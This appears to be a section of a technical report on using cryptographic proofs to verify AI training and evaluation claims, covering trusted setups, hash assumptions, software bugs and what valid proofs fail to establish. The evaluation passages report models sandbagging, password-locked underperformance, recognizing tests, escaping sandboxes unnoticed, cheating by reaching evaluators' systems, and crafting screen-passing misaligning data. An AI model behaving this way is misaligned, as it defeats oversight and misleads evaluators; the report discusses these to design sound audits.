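Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero knowledge, but that would remove much of the advantage. A path through Llama-2-7B involves about 1.1 million multiplications. If each takes 90 constraints and a GPU can prove a million constraints per second, one GPU would need over a minute and a half to prove one path, not counting hashing. FlashProve can prove an entire forward pass of a much larger model in less time, although only in integer arithmetic.

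## Trusted setup, cryptographic assumptions and software faults

With any proof system, the auditor relies on a program called the verifier to check the developer's proof. The verifier can accept a false claim if the developer knows a secret behind the system's public parameters, if one of the system's mathematical assumptions is wrong, or if the software has a bug. These risks apply to both training and evaluation proofs, and the long recursive chains that training needs add others.

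### The secret behind a trusted setup

Some of the smallest proofs use pairings, operations on elliptic curves that let a verifier check a product of numbers it cannot see. The Groth16 proof system uses them to make proofs of about 200 bytes. Many other systems use pairings through KZG, a method for committing to a polynomial and later proving its value at any point. One of these systems is ZKTorch, which merges the proofs for the parts of a model's answer. Chen and colleagues explain the setup it needs.

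Someone chooses a secret number τ and publishes the points G, τG, τ²G and so on, where G is a point on the curve. Nobody knows a practical way to work out τ from these points with an ordinary computer. But anyone can combine the points to get f(τ)·G for a polynomial f, and that point is the commitment to f.

Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 97, τ is 5, and the developer commits to f(X) = X² + 1. To prove that f(2) is 5, it divides f(X) − 5 by X − 2. This leaves no remainder because the claim is true:

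```
commitment   f(5) = 26
proof        q(X) = (X² + 1 − 5)/(X − 2) = X + 2,   so q(5) = 7
check        7 · (5 − 2) = 26 − 5
```

In a real system, the verifier sees each of these numbers only as a multiple of G and uses a pairing for the check. If the developer falsely claimed that f(2) is 9, the division would leave a remainder, and the developer could not build a proof from the published points. Someone who knew that τ is 5 could skip the division. They would only need a number that gives 26 − 9 = 17 when multiplied by 3, which is 38 with wrap-around at 97. A developer that knew τ could therefore forge a proof of any training history or test score.

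The auditor could not detect the forgery. Chen and colleagues explain that in KZG-based systems, the simulator used to define zero knowledge relies on τ, so forged proofs look just like genuine ones. A leak of τ would not expose the weights, provided that the parameters are well formed and the developer mixes randomness into its commitments.

### Who would run the ceremony?

Groups generate the parameters in a ceremony to avoid relying on one person to forget τ. The first participant might pick 3 and publish the points for τ = 3. The second picks 5 and multiplies each point by the matching power of 5, and a third does the same with 7. The final τ is 3·5·7 = 105, or 8 after wrapping around at 97. Each participant also publishes a short proof that their contribution was well formed. Nobody knows τ, and recovering it takes all the factors, so the parameters are safe if even one participant deletes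 their factor. Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 collected more than 140,000 contributions.

An auditor that only needs to convince itself can choose τ alone, without a ceremony. Knowing τ would let it forge proofs, but no one else would be relying on them. The developer just has to check that the parameters are well formed. Anyone else who relied on the result would have to trust that the auditor had not given τ to the developer.

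Rival companies or states could each contribute a factor, and each would then have to trust only its own staff and computers, even if all the others colluded. The organizer could be almost anyone, because every participant can check that the final parameters include its contribution. Outsiders who did not take part would lack these assurances. A state that joined later could add its own factor to the existing parameters, but developers would then have to remake their commitments under the new parameters, and the older proofs would still not convince the newcomer.

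Groth16 needs a new setup for every circuit, while the PLONK family of systems can reuse a universal one, as Wang notes in describing ZK-DeepSeek. Changing the architecture or batch size of a training run would usually change the circuit, so a developer using Groth16 would need another setup ceremony. The participants would have to see the circuit to check that the setup parameters matched it, which would reveal the architecture that the developer wants to hide.

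A universal setup avoids both problems, but it has a maximum size. Committing to a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns as one polynomial takes 268 million points, or about 13 gigabytes, and every participant would have to process all of them. The largest parameter set in Ethereum's ceremony had 32,768 points. ZKTorch needs only a smaller set because it treats each row of a matrix as its own polynomial.

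### Doing without a setup

Inner-product systems also use elliptic curves, but they derive their public points by hashing a known phrase, so there is no τ for anyone to keep. Their proofs are only a few kilobytes, but the time needed to check them grows in proportion to the length of the committed data. Halo's slow calculation, which the prover postpones to the end of the chain, is a check of this kind, and Nova's simplest version has one too.

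Wang says that ZK-DeepSeek needs no trusted setup, but also that it uses "universal and updatable" reference strings, a phrase that normally refers to systems like KZG. ZK-DeepSeek's curves lack the pairings that KZG requires, so it almost certainly needs no trusted setup.

Users of a hash-based system only have to agree on the hash function, but the proofs are much larger. FlashProve's are about 19 megabytes each, nearly 100,000 times the size of a Groth16 proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a hash-based prover for models with about 30 billion weights, whose proofs are 106 to 477 megabytes and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core.

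Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a developer's secret weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can safely be used for at most 688,127 batches of requests. A test of 10,000 items in batches of 24 would use 417 of those, so the limit hardly affects an audit, though it matters for a busy public service.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes another hash-based design, which checks random parts of a model's native floating-point computation. The provider publishes a one-time "setup proof" about its commitment to the model. Despite the name, this proof involves no secret parameters.

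| System | What its commitments rely on | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|
| ezkl | elliptic curves with pairings | yes, universal |
| ZKTorch | elliptic curves with pairings | yes, universal |
| ZK-DeepSeek | elliptic curves, inner-product method | no |
| Nova, simplest version | elliptic curves, inner-product method | no |
| FlashProve | hash functions | no |
| Sable | hash functions | no |
| FlashProve-Next | hash functions | no |

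Developers can therefore avoid a trusted setup. FlashProve, the system with the strongest results on a very large model, doesn't have one, and a government institute can easily store its 19-megabyte proof. Setups are popular mainly because they allow smaller proofs, and blockchains charge for every byte. Some zkVMs wrap their last proof in a Groth16 proof for this reason, but an auditor can ask for the unwrapped version.

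### Security proofs for long chains

The extractor in an IVC security proof has to recover the secret inputs of every step. It starts with the last step, whose secret inputs include the previous proof. To go back another step, it has to treat its own first stage as a prover and extract from that. If each stage takes twice as much work as the one before, 30 steps take about a billion times as much work as one, and a million steps are infeasible. The security theorem does not cover a chain of that length, because it rules out cheating only if the extractor is efficient.

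The difficulty in proving security for long computations comes entirely from nested extraction. The chance of error at each step adds up to very little. If a false step passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the total over a million steps is still only about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Shallow trees have better security proofs because they reduce the nesting. A binary tree over a million steps has only 20 levels.

In 2023 Alessandro Chiesa, Ziyi Guan, Shahar Samocha and Eylon Yogev showed that when certain hash-based SNARKs verify one another, the whole chain is about as secure as a single proof in an idealized model. For those systems, the result supports engineers' long-standing practice of choosing parameters as if recursion did not reduce security. It holds because an extractor can read the secret inputs directly from the list of values that the prover hashed, without rerunning the prover. It does not carry over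 to folding schemes such as Nova, whose extractors rerun the prover with different challenges. An auditor who wants a proven security bound for a million updates therefore has a reason to prefer hash-based proofs or shallow trees.

### Proving statements about a hash function

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns a fresh random output for every new input. In recursion, each step's circuit contains the verifier, which calls the hash function. A circuit cannot compute a random oracle because a random oracle has no formula. The circuit must therefore use a concrete hash function such as SHA-256, which conflicts with the proof's assumption that the hash is random.

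Chiesa and Tromer's hardware tokens avoided this problem because a circuit could check a token's signature on a random answer without calculating the answer. Systems without tokens assume that the SNARK stays secure once a real hash function replaces the oracle.

Theorists have since partly closed this gap. In 2022 and 2023, Megan Chen, Chiesa, Nicholas Spooner and others defined idealized hash functions whose answers can be verified inside a proof, and built proof-carrying data that is secure in that model. Real hash functions only approximate the ideal. In 2022, Omer Paneth and Rafael Pass avoided random oracles by building IVC on a standard assumption about lattices. Their scheme covers only deterministic computations, but an auditor of secret weights needs a proof that the developer knows suitable secret inputs.

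The choice of hash function adds another assumption. Cryptographers have studied Poseidon for less time than SHA-256 or BLAKE2, and the simple algebra that makes it efficient to prove might also help an attacker. Solberg avoids this risk by using the conventional hash BLAKE3 everywhere. Checking a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 4.2 million calls to BLAKE3's inner function, down from 17.8 million before optimization. Solberg's circuit proves each call in 2.8 microseconds, so proving all of them would take about 12 seconds. That would be fast enough to make BLAKE3 practical, though the rest of the recursive system does not exist yet.

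In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the gap between real and ideal hash functions can matter in practice. For a standard proof system based on GKR, they designed a computation for which a prover can get a false result accepted, whichever hash function the system uses. Earlier examples had used contrived protocols. The attack works only if the cheater designs the computation, and it doesn't work on an ordinary forward pass or training update. The auditor should therefore choose the step function F or inspect it before the run. Either is harder if the developer wants to keep the architecture secret.

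### The conjectures behind hash-based proofs

In most hash-based systems, the prover turns its data into a polynomial and commits to a long table of the polynomial's values. This encoding is called a Reed–Solomon code. If the polynomials have 1,000 coefficients and the tables have 2,000 entries, two different polynomials agree at no more than 999 points, so their tables differ in more than half of the entries. A cheating prover may commit to a table that matches no such polynomial, and the verifier looks for this by checking random entries.

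Checking thousands of tables separately would take too long, so the verifier checks a random combination of them. This is safe only if bad tables rarely combine into a good one. Designers need roughly this property: if f + z·g is close to a valid table for enough values of z, then the tables f and g must each be close to a valid table (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*).

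How close is close enough affects the size of the proof. For a table twice as long as the polynomial, mathematicians have proved the property for tables that differ from a valid one in up to about 29% of entries. Many designers relied on a conjecture that it holds almost up to 50%. The number of random checks needed for 100-bit security, meaning a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that a false table passes, then differs by a factor of two:

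```
proved bound        0.707^q = 2^-100     q = 200 checks
conjectured bound   0.5^q   = 2^-100     q = 100 checks
```

The proved bound gives a system that makes 100 checks only 50 bits of security. With Fiat–Shamir, a cheating prover can retry in private, and at ten billion hashes per second it would make 2⁵⁰ attempts in about 31 hours. No theorem rules out such an attack, though one may not exist.

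The strongest form of the conjecture was disproved in November 2025. The security firm zkSecurity counted six papers on the subject within a week, three of which disproved it. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refuted several related conjectures behind widely used proof systems. The counterexamples in *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) involve tables that become vastly longer than the polynomial, unlike those in practical systems. A slightly weaker conjecture may still be true, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys what remains open.

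According to the Ethereum Foundation's *better codes challenge* (2026), deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security but fully achieve it only if the conjectures hold. The foundation is offering a prize for settling them. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the foundation also wants teams building proof systems for Ethereum to reach 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026 and to give a formal argument that their recursion is sound.

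An auditor can insist on parameters that rely only on proved bounds, so it need not wait for further mathematical results. Sable already uses such parameters and has a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³. That figure includes the protection from a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes to solve, which the prover must solve again for every retry. A prover that could compute 2⁸⁰ hashes would have about a one in 8 million chance of getting a false proof accepted.

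### Quantum computers and lattices

A large quantum computer could solve the elliptic-curve problem that protects both the pairing-based and the inner-product systems. It could also calculate τ from the published points, however many people took part in the ceremony. A proof received before such machines existed would still be good evidence, provided that the auditor recorded the date it arrived.

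Commitments have to stay secure for longer than proofs. A developer that used elliptic curves to commit to a training dataset in 2026 might be able to open the commitment to a different dataset in 2040 with a quantum computer. Publishing a SHA-256 hash of the data with the original commitment would prevent this and take very little computation. Quantum computers are less of a threat to secrecy here than they are for encryption, because many elliptic-curve commitments include enough randomness to hide the data even from an opponent with unlimited computing power.

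Razzaq reports Anthropic's view that FlashProve's reliance on hash functions gives it post-quantum security. Hash-based proofs avoid the elliptic-curve problem, but quantum search would still speed up the search for challenges that let a false proof pass. It reduces the number of attempts to roughly its square root, so an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ would require about 2⁵¹ quantum steps. Those steps would be very slow and expensive, but a cautious designer would want a larger margin for proofs that must stay secure for decades.

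Lattice-based folding tries to combine quantum resistance with commitments that the prover can add together. The prover writes its data as a list w of small whole numbers and commits to A·w, where A is a public matrix. Anyone who found two different lists of small numbers with the same commitment could subtract them to get a nonzero solution s to A·s = 0, also made of small numbers. Such a solution is believed to be hard to find, even with a quantum computer. Because the commitments can be added, folding works much as in Nova. But the folded list w₁ + r·w₂ contains larger numbers than w₁ and w₂, and the commitment is secure only for small ones. The prover therefore has to keep splitting the numbers into small digits and prove that it did so, which partly explains the dispute over the recursion overhead of these schemes.

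Lattice folding schemes such as Neo save time and space by using a matrix with a repeating algebraic structure, which an attacker might be able to exploit. The US encryption and signature standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use structured lattices, so cryptographers closely study attacks on such lattices. But folding schemes use different parameters, so their designers would have to check each scheme separately against any new attack. An attack that needed a large quantum computer would not let a developer forge a lattice-based proof today.

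Lattice schemes may still have undiscovered weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK relies on a different problem from the one in lattice folding, but AI systems are now testing new assumptions much faster than cryptographers could alone. That is a good reason to use hash-based proofs until the lattice schemes have withstood more of this testing.

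### Faults in the software

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that several proof systems could accept false statements, and the developers fixed the faults. *If It Compiles, It Is Correct*, from the software company LambdaClass, reports that audits and thousands of test cases have repeatedly missed errors in proof systems. Such a fault is probably more dangerous to an auditor than any of the unproved assumptions, because exploiting it requires no mathematical breakthrough.

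The auditor mostly needs the verifier and the equations to be right. If a bug in the prover produces a bad proof, a correct verifier will reject it. The developer has more reason to worry about the prover, because a prover that misuses its random numbers could leak the weights through otherwise valid proofs.

Recursion makes faults harder to repair. If an auditor has stored a separate proof for each test item and later learns that its verifier was faulty, it can recheck every proof with a corrected verifier. In an IVC chain, the faulty verifier ran inside every step, and the developer may have deleted the earlier proofs. The only remedy is to prove the run again from saved checkpoints, so an auditor of a long run should ask the developer to keep them for some years.

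The most promising defense is formal verification. People or AI systems write a mathematical proof about a program in a language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program called a kernel checks every step. FlashProve comes with two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean for reference. Pogorelec reports that the team proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but they might still disagree on a proof designed to fool the C++ version. For an important claim, an auditor could run the slow verifier as well.

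The formal proof also leaves much unchecked. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol written in Lean and running code, and the team does not promise that all three match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the team provides a visual tool to help. Nobody has formally verified the prover. Formal verification also cannot remove Anthropic's conflict of interest as a frontier developer that auditors might want to check. The specification and code are public, so a regulator could commission its own verifier from people with no ties to Anthropic.

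### What a machine-checked proof covers

The sampled audits of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would run inside a zkVM, which proves a program one instruction at a time. In October 2025 Succinct, which makes the zkVM SP1, announced that it and Nethermind had used Lean to verify SP1's circuits for 62 instructions. But Gunton reviewed the work for the Ethereum Foundation and found complete, correct proofs for only 51 of them (*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, 2026).

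Of 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, 40 had proper proofs, but only 7 of 10 control-flow instructions and 4 of 11 memory instructions did. One theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem although it proved nothing about the circuit. Four other theorems compared the circuit with the wrong instruction. An AI-assisted audit found these mistakes, and the circuit that the contradictory theorem was meant to verify turned out to be correct.

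Ordinary testing had found a separate bug in a jump instruction, which Succinct fixed. The bug stopped SP1 from producing proofs for some valid programs, but it did not let anyone prove a false statement. The verification effort had not tried to rule out this kind of failure. It also assumed the correctness of the parts of SP1 that connect one instruction to the next and keep memory consistent. A newer Lean project from Succinct, listed in the package index Reservoir, starts from the constraints that SP1's circuits actually enforce. The floating-point circuits for a training audit do not exist yet and would need to be formally verified from scratch.

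AI systems have made formal verification much faster. When Succinct used Claude to check its zero-knowledge protocols in Lean, people spent one to two times as long on the job as on writing the paper, instead of the usual ten times. Claude wrote most of the proofs on its own, and people spent most of their time on the definitions and theorem statements, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Claude's drafts sometimes gave the hypothetical cheating prover less information than a real one would have, which would have made the theorem easier to prove but less useful. A full protocol can take a thousand lines of definitions, and someone the auditor trusts has to read all of them.

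Song's *FlashProve-Next* labels each technical claim as, for example, proved in Lean, assumed, measured or still open. The Lean files contain 696 declarations with no unfinished proofs, but the zero-knowledge argument for the newest version of the prover is still marked open. The soundness guarantee also depends on thresholds that the user sets. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% requires about 6.6 times as much proving.

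## What a valid proof does not establish

Even if the verifier has no bugs, a valid proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations does not establish that the developer complied with a limit of that size. The proof covers one training run, and the developer could have carried out another.

### Runs that the developer does not mention

A developer can use a SNARK to prove that it trained a particular model on a particular dataset, with the weights and documents as secret inputs. It cannot prove this way that it trained no other large model, because it has no set of inputs that would demonstrate this.

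A declared run can also depend on an undeclared one. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, uses it to generate ten trillion tokens of text, and trains a new model with 150 billion weights on that text. The developer can truthfully prove that the new run took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Deriving the starting weights from a public seed would not prevent this, because much of what the secret model learned reaches the new model through the text.

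An auditor checking a claim that something did not happen needs evidence from outside the proof. Baker and colleagues separate two tasks: checking that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Proofs of training help with the first task. The second requires the auditor to account for the chips in known data centers and look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues chose to track computing rather than electricity, data or algorithms because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to track.

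Compute accounting subtracts the operations a developer has proven from the total its chips could have performed. A developer with 16,384 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could perform 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. If it proves a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵, another 1.9 × 10²⁵ remain unexplained, enough for a second run above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The developer has to show what else the chips did, or that they were idle. Power meters can help because busy chips draw more electricity, but the same chips could perform 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a 5% error could conceal a run of 10²⁵.

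The network records that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose could expose traffic that no declared job explains. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions another idea, from Mauricio Baker of RAND, for basing proofs of what a data center is doing on tests of a machine's memory. In a simple version, the auditor would fill all the memory that the declared work does not need with random data, then ask for pieces of it back at unpredictable moments. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. If the declared model needs 300, the auditor's data would fill the other 340, leaving no room for a second large model.

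These methods work only on machines that the auditor knows about. If a verification system would catch 99% of undeclared runs in known data centers but only 40% of those in hidden ones, a cheating developer would use a hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system by its weakest part, which here gives a detection rate of about 40%. A developer could also evade a limit of 10²⁵ operations by performing 6 × 10²⁴ in known data centers and another 6 × 10²⁴ in hidden ones. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

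Nuclear inspectors also need to detect undeclared work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material and visit sites, and that a 1997 agreement added environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of such work. AI training leaves no comparable environmental traces, but it does involve many people who could report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews fairly simple to set up. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

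Small jobs are much harder to rule out. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. To verify a developer's claim that it never fine-tuned a model to help with chemical weapons, an auditor would have to rule out a job that one server might finish in a day, which is far too little computation to show up in the accounts of a large data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that much of the danger will come from further training of existing models or from running them. Even a complete account of large training runs would not cover these risks.

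### What the data contain

A commitment to a dataset fixes the data without revealing what they contain. Suppose a developer claims that its billion documents include no papers on dangerous viruses. The auditor could list such papers and ask for a proof that none of them is in the Merkle tree. The developer can provide this if it has sorted the documents by hash and proved that the order is correct. If two neighboring documents have the hashes 31 and 58, no document with the hash 44 is in the tree. But changing a single comma in a paper gives it a completely different hash, so this proof excludes only exact copies.

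A filter inside the proof excludes more, because the step function can run an agreed program on every document and reject any that the program flags. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list data filters among the claims a developer should be able to prove about a run. A valid proof lets the auditor know that the filter passed every document, but not that it classified them all correctly. If the developer collected 5,000 dangerous papers and the filter misses 2% of them, 100 remain in the training data.

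A developer that knows the filter can also rewrite papers until they pass. It could shift every letter one place along the alphabet, so that "virus" becomes "wjsvt", and a model that saw enough of this text might learn to read it. Baker and colleagues consider deliberately disguised data a challenge to identify, even for checks that use special hardware. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude, practicing against a safety screen, had written training data that passed the screen but made a small research model misaligned.

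Claims about where data came from need evidence from the supplier. A publisher could sign each document it licenses, and the step function could check the signatures. This would prove that the publisher supplied the documents, but not that it had the right to sell them or that their contents are true.

Text generated by another model is harder to trace. That model may have been trained on the excluded virus papers and may paraphrase them in its output. The developer could use proof-carrying data to link the new model's proof to a proof of how it trained the older model, but the auditor would then need to know what was in the older model's training data.

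### Correct training, bad model

Even with the right data, a developer can follow a procedure exactly and get a bad model. In the one-weight example, a step size of 0.5 moved the weight from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5, toward its best value of 4. With a step size of 2.5, the weight goes to 10, then −5, then 17.5, moving further from 4 each time. Both runs follow the declared rule, so the developer can produce a valid proof for either. Failures in real models are less obvious. If a developer rewards a model for answers that people like, the model may learn to flatter them, and the IVC proof would still be valid because every update followed the declared procedure.

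The random seed also gives the developer some control over the result. Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer that picks the seed can bias the model while running the algorithm correctly, and they propose proving facts about the final model instead of the whole training process. Suppose a model's refusal rate on harmful requests has a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds. The best of 100 seeds will then be about 2.5 points above average. No developer can afford 100 frontier training runs, but many could repeat a short fine-tuning run 100 times.

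The auditor can prevent this by contributing to the seed. The developer commits to a secret number k, and the auditor replies with a random number r. The seed has a 1 in every binary place where the two numbers differ:

```
developer's k   1011
auditor's r     0110
seed            1101
```

The developer then proves that it used this seed, without revealing it. Neither side can control the seed, because each fixes its number without knowing the other's. The developer might still abandon a disappointing run and ask for a new r, so the auditor has to count the requests. The developer also has to commit to the dataset and the rest of the recipe before it receives r. Otherwise it could try many learning rates instead of many seeds.

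Tan and colleagues propose an alternative in which the developer proves "optimum vicinity", their term for final weights that are close to the mathematically best weights for the committed data. This removes most of the seed's influence, because any seed then has to lead to nearly the same model.

A developer can prove this without knowing the best weights. Suppose a graph of the error is shaped like a bowl, and its slope changes by at least m for every unit of distance from the lowest point. Then:

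```
distance from the best weight  ≤  size of the gradient / m
```

In the one-weight example, the gradient is w − 4 and m is 1. At a weight of 3.5, the gradient is −0.5, so the weight is at most 0.5 from the best value. An auditor who allows a distance of at most 1 would reject a false final weight of 9, because the gradient there is 5. The proof needs only one gradient over the whole dataset, so its size does not depend on the number of updates.

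Functions with this bowl shape are called convex. Logistic regression has a convex error function, and a small penalty on large weights makes it steep enough for the formula. Neural networks do not have convex error functions. For example, suppose a network with two weights predicts y = w₂·w₁·x, and the right answer for x = 1 is 1. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0.5, or −1 and −1 all give zero error, so there is no single best point to be near. At 0 and 0, the gradient is zero even though the prediction is wrong. The method therefore cannot replace a proof of training for a language model. Even when a model's error function is convex, the best fit to biased data is biased.

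### What a proved score measures

An auditor checking an evaluation claim can ignore the training and look at the model's behavior, but still has to interpret the score. Suppose a developer proves that its model correctly answered 12% of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on chemical weapons. Guessing would give about 25%, and 12% is more than nine standard deviations below that. Either the model refused many of the questions, or it knew right answers and avoided them. A model that hid its knowledge more carefully would aim for 25%, so that it seemed to be guessing.

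The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, published by the law firm CMS in January 2026, reports that AISI had not found evidence of models doing so spontaneously. Even if the auditor sets the instructions before each question, the developer could train the model to underperform unless a secret password appears. The proof of the low score would be valid, and the auditor would have no reason to guess the password.

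A model might also behave well because it recognizes a test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) cites a December 2026 AISI report. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. The 96% figure is not the share of misleading results, because a model can suspect a test and still act normally. But AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

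Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test may also miss suspicions it doesn't write down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning can probably recognize a test without mentioning it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

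The auditor can make test items look more like ordinary use, for example by adapting real requests. It could also look for hidden knowledge by asking the developer to fine-tune the committed model briefly on similar questions with correct answers, then prove both the fine-tuning and the new score. If the score jumped from 12% to 70% after a few hundred updates, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. This test would not uncover every hidden ability, but proving LoRA fine-tuning may take little enough computation to make it practical.

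The scoring rule can affect a result as much as the model does. AISI also tested whether models could escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without alerting a monitor. According to 凤凰网, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes episodes in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its episodes. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes there. A developer could prove either number about the same weights, so the auditor has to choose the scoring rule before seeing the results.

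Some test items are broken. AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A valid proof that the model scored zero on this item would give no information about the model's hacking ability.

### Linking the tested model to the served one

Users also need to know that they are getting the model that passed the test. To show this, the developer can publish its commitment to the weights, C_W, along with the proved score. When it later answers a user, it attaches a proof that the weights behind C_W produced the answer. The user checks the proof and confirms that C_W is the same string as in the audit. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that such proofs could also protect developers by exposing insiders who tamper with a model in use.

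The developer has to prove a test only once, but it has to go on proving answers for as long as it serves the model. At FlashProve's published speed, proving every answer from a service that handles a trillion tokens a day would require:

```
proving   10¹² ÷ 110 tokens/s          ≈  9.1 billion GPU-seconds a day  ≈  105,000 GPUs
cost      2.5 million GPU-hours × $2   ≈  $5 million a day
proofs    10¹² ÷ 1,024 × 18.78 MB      ≈  18 petabytes a day
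```

Proving a sample costs far less. The developer commits to all of the day's answers, and the auditor then picks 1,000 at random. Proving these takes under three GPU-hours and costs about $5. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of its answers, the auditor would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing it. The sample does little for any one customer, because the developer might substitute another model only for that customer, and a sample of 1,000 from hundreds of millions of daily answers could easily miss it. A customer could request proofs of its own answers, at half a cent to three cents each. It should make the request after receiving an answer, so that the developer cannot save the approved model for answers it knows it will have to prove.

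Each commitment also supports a limited number of proofs. FlashProve's limit is about 16.5 million, which would last about 45 years at 1,000 proofs a day, but a service that proved every answer in the example would need about 59 new commitments a day. Each would look unrelated to the last, so the developer would also have to prove that they all contain the same weights. Otherwise, users could no longer trace an answer back to the tested model.

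Developers replace their models often, and every new version needs a new commitment and, ideally, a new test. A proof that the developer made the new version by lightly fine-tuning the tested one would not show that the old test score still applies, since a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

The same weights can behave differently in another setting. A developer might test a model with hidden instructions to refuse questions about weapons and a filter that blocks dangerous answers, then serve it without either. To address this, the developer can commit to the instructions along with the weights and prove that each served answer used both. If the filter is itself a model, it needs its own proof of inference. Tools are harder to cover because a commitment to the weights does not limit which tools a customer connects to them. A model that failed a chemistry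 test from memory might pass it with a web search.

### What the public statement gives away

An outsider can learn a good deal from the public statement and from the form of the proof:

| What the auditor sees | What it can work out | How the developer can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| the step function F | the architecture and training recipe | keep them in a private specification |
| the number of updates and the operations in each | the total computing used | prove only that the total is below a limit |
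| 30 hashes in every Merkle path | between 2²⁹ and 2³⁰ documents | add empty documents |
| 12 rounds of sumcheck for a matrix product | a sum of between 2,049 and 4,096 terms | pad the matrices |
| the date of each published commitment | when the run started, paused or went back to a checkpoint | publish only at the end |
| exact scores on chosen texts | whether the model has memorized them | prove only that a score is within a range |

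An auditor can sometimes combine two harmless-looking figures to work out a third. For example, an auditor who knows that a model has 405 billion weights (P) and that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (C) can use the formula C ≈ 6·P·D to estimate that the training data contained about 15.6 trillion tokens (D). Most of the remedies in the table have drawbacks. Padding a matrix can nearly double its size, and publishing commitments only at the end would prevent the auditor from checking the run while it was in progress.

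Hiding a model's weights does not also hide its architecture. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT protocol hides the weights and all intermediate values, but the auditor knows the architecture. The private specification that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would hide the architecture too, since the same public program could check many different architectures. The auditor then couldn't inspect the specification for mistakes or tricks. For example, if the number of operations in each update came from the specification, the developer could enter half the true number. The public program therefore has to calculate the count from the matrix sizes.

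Weights are usually a more important secret than the architecture, because a rival with only the architecture still has to find the data and pay for the training. A developer might therefore show the architecture to one regulator bound to secrecy and hide it from everyone else. That would be harder to arrange between rival states.

Scores also reveal something about the weights. If a model computes y = w·x + b, an auditor who asks for the exact outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 learns b and w + b, which determine the whole model. Each proof is still zero-knowledge, because the outputs are part of the public statement. Large models are safer in this respect, because ten thousand 32-bit scores contain at most 40 kilobytes of information, while the compressed weights of Llama 4 Maverick take up 232 gigabytes.

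Forty kilobytes is still enough to expose particular secrets. Measuring the loss on a single text, as Liang and colleagues suggest, would help an auditor look for copyrighted books that the model has memorized. It would also let an auditor complete the sentence "The door code is" with each of the 10,000 four-digit numbers and see which gave the lowest loss. But the developer sees the texts before it proves anything, so it can refuse suspicious ones.

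Baker and colleagues point out that a test can also return just "pass" or "fail", which gives the auditor at most one bit of information each time. Repeated tests could still reveal a lot, since 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number out of 10,000. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number of tests as well as the form of the results.

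## How attested hardware and re-execution compare

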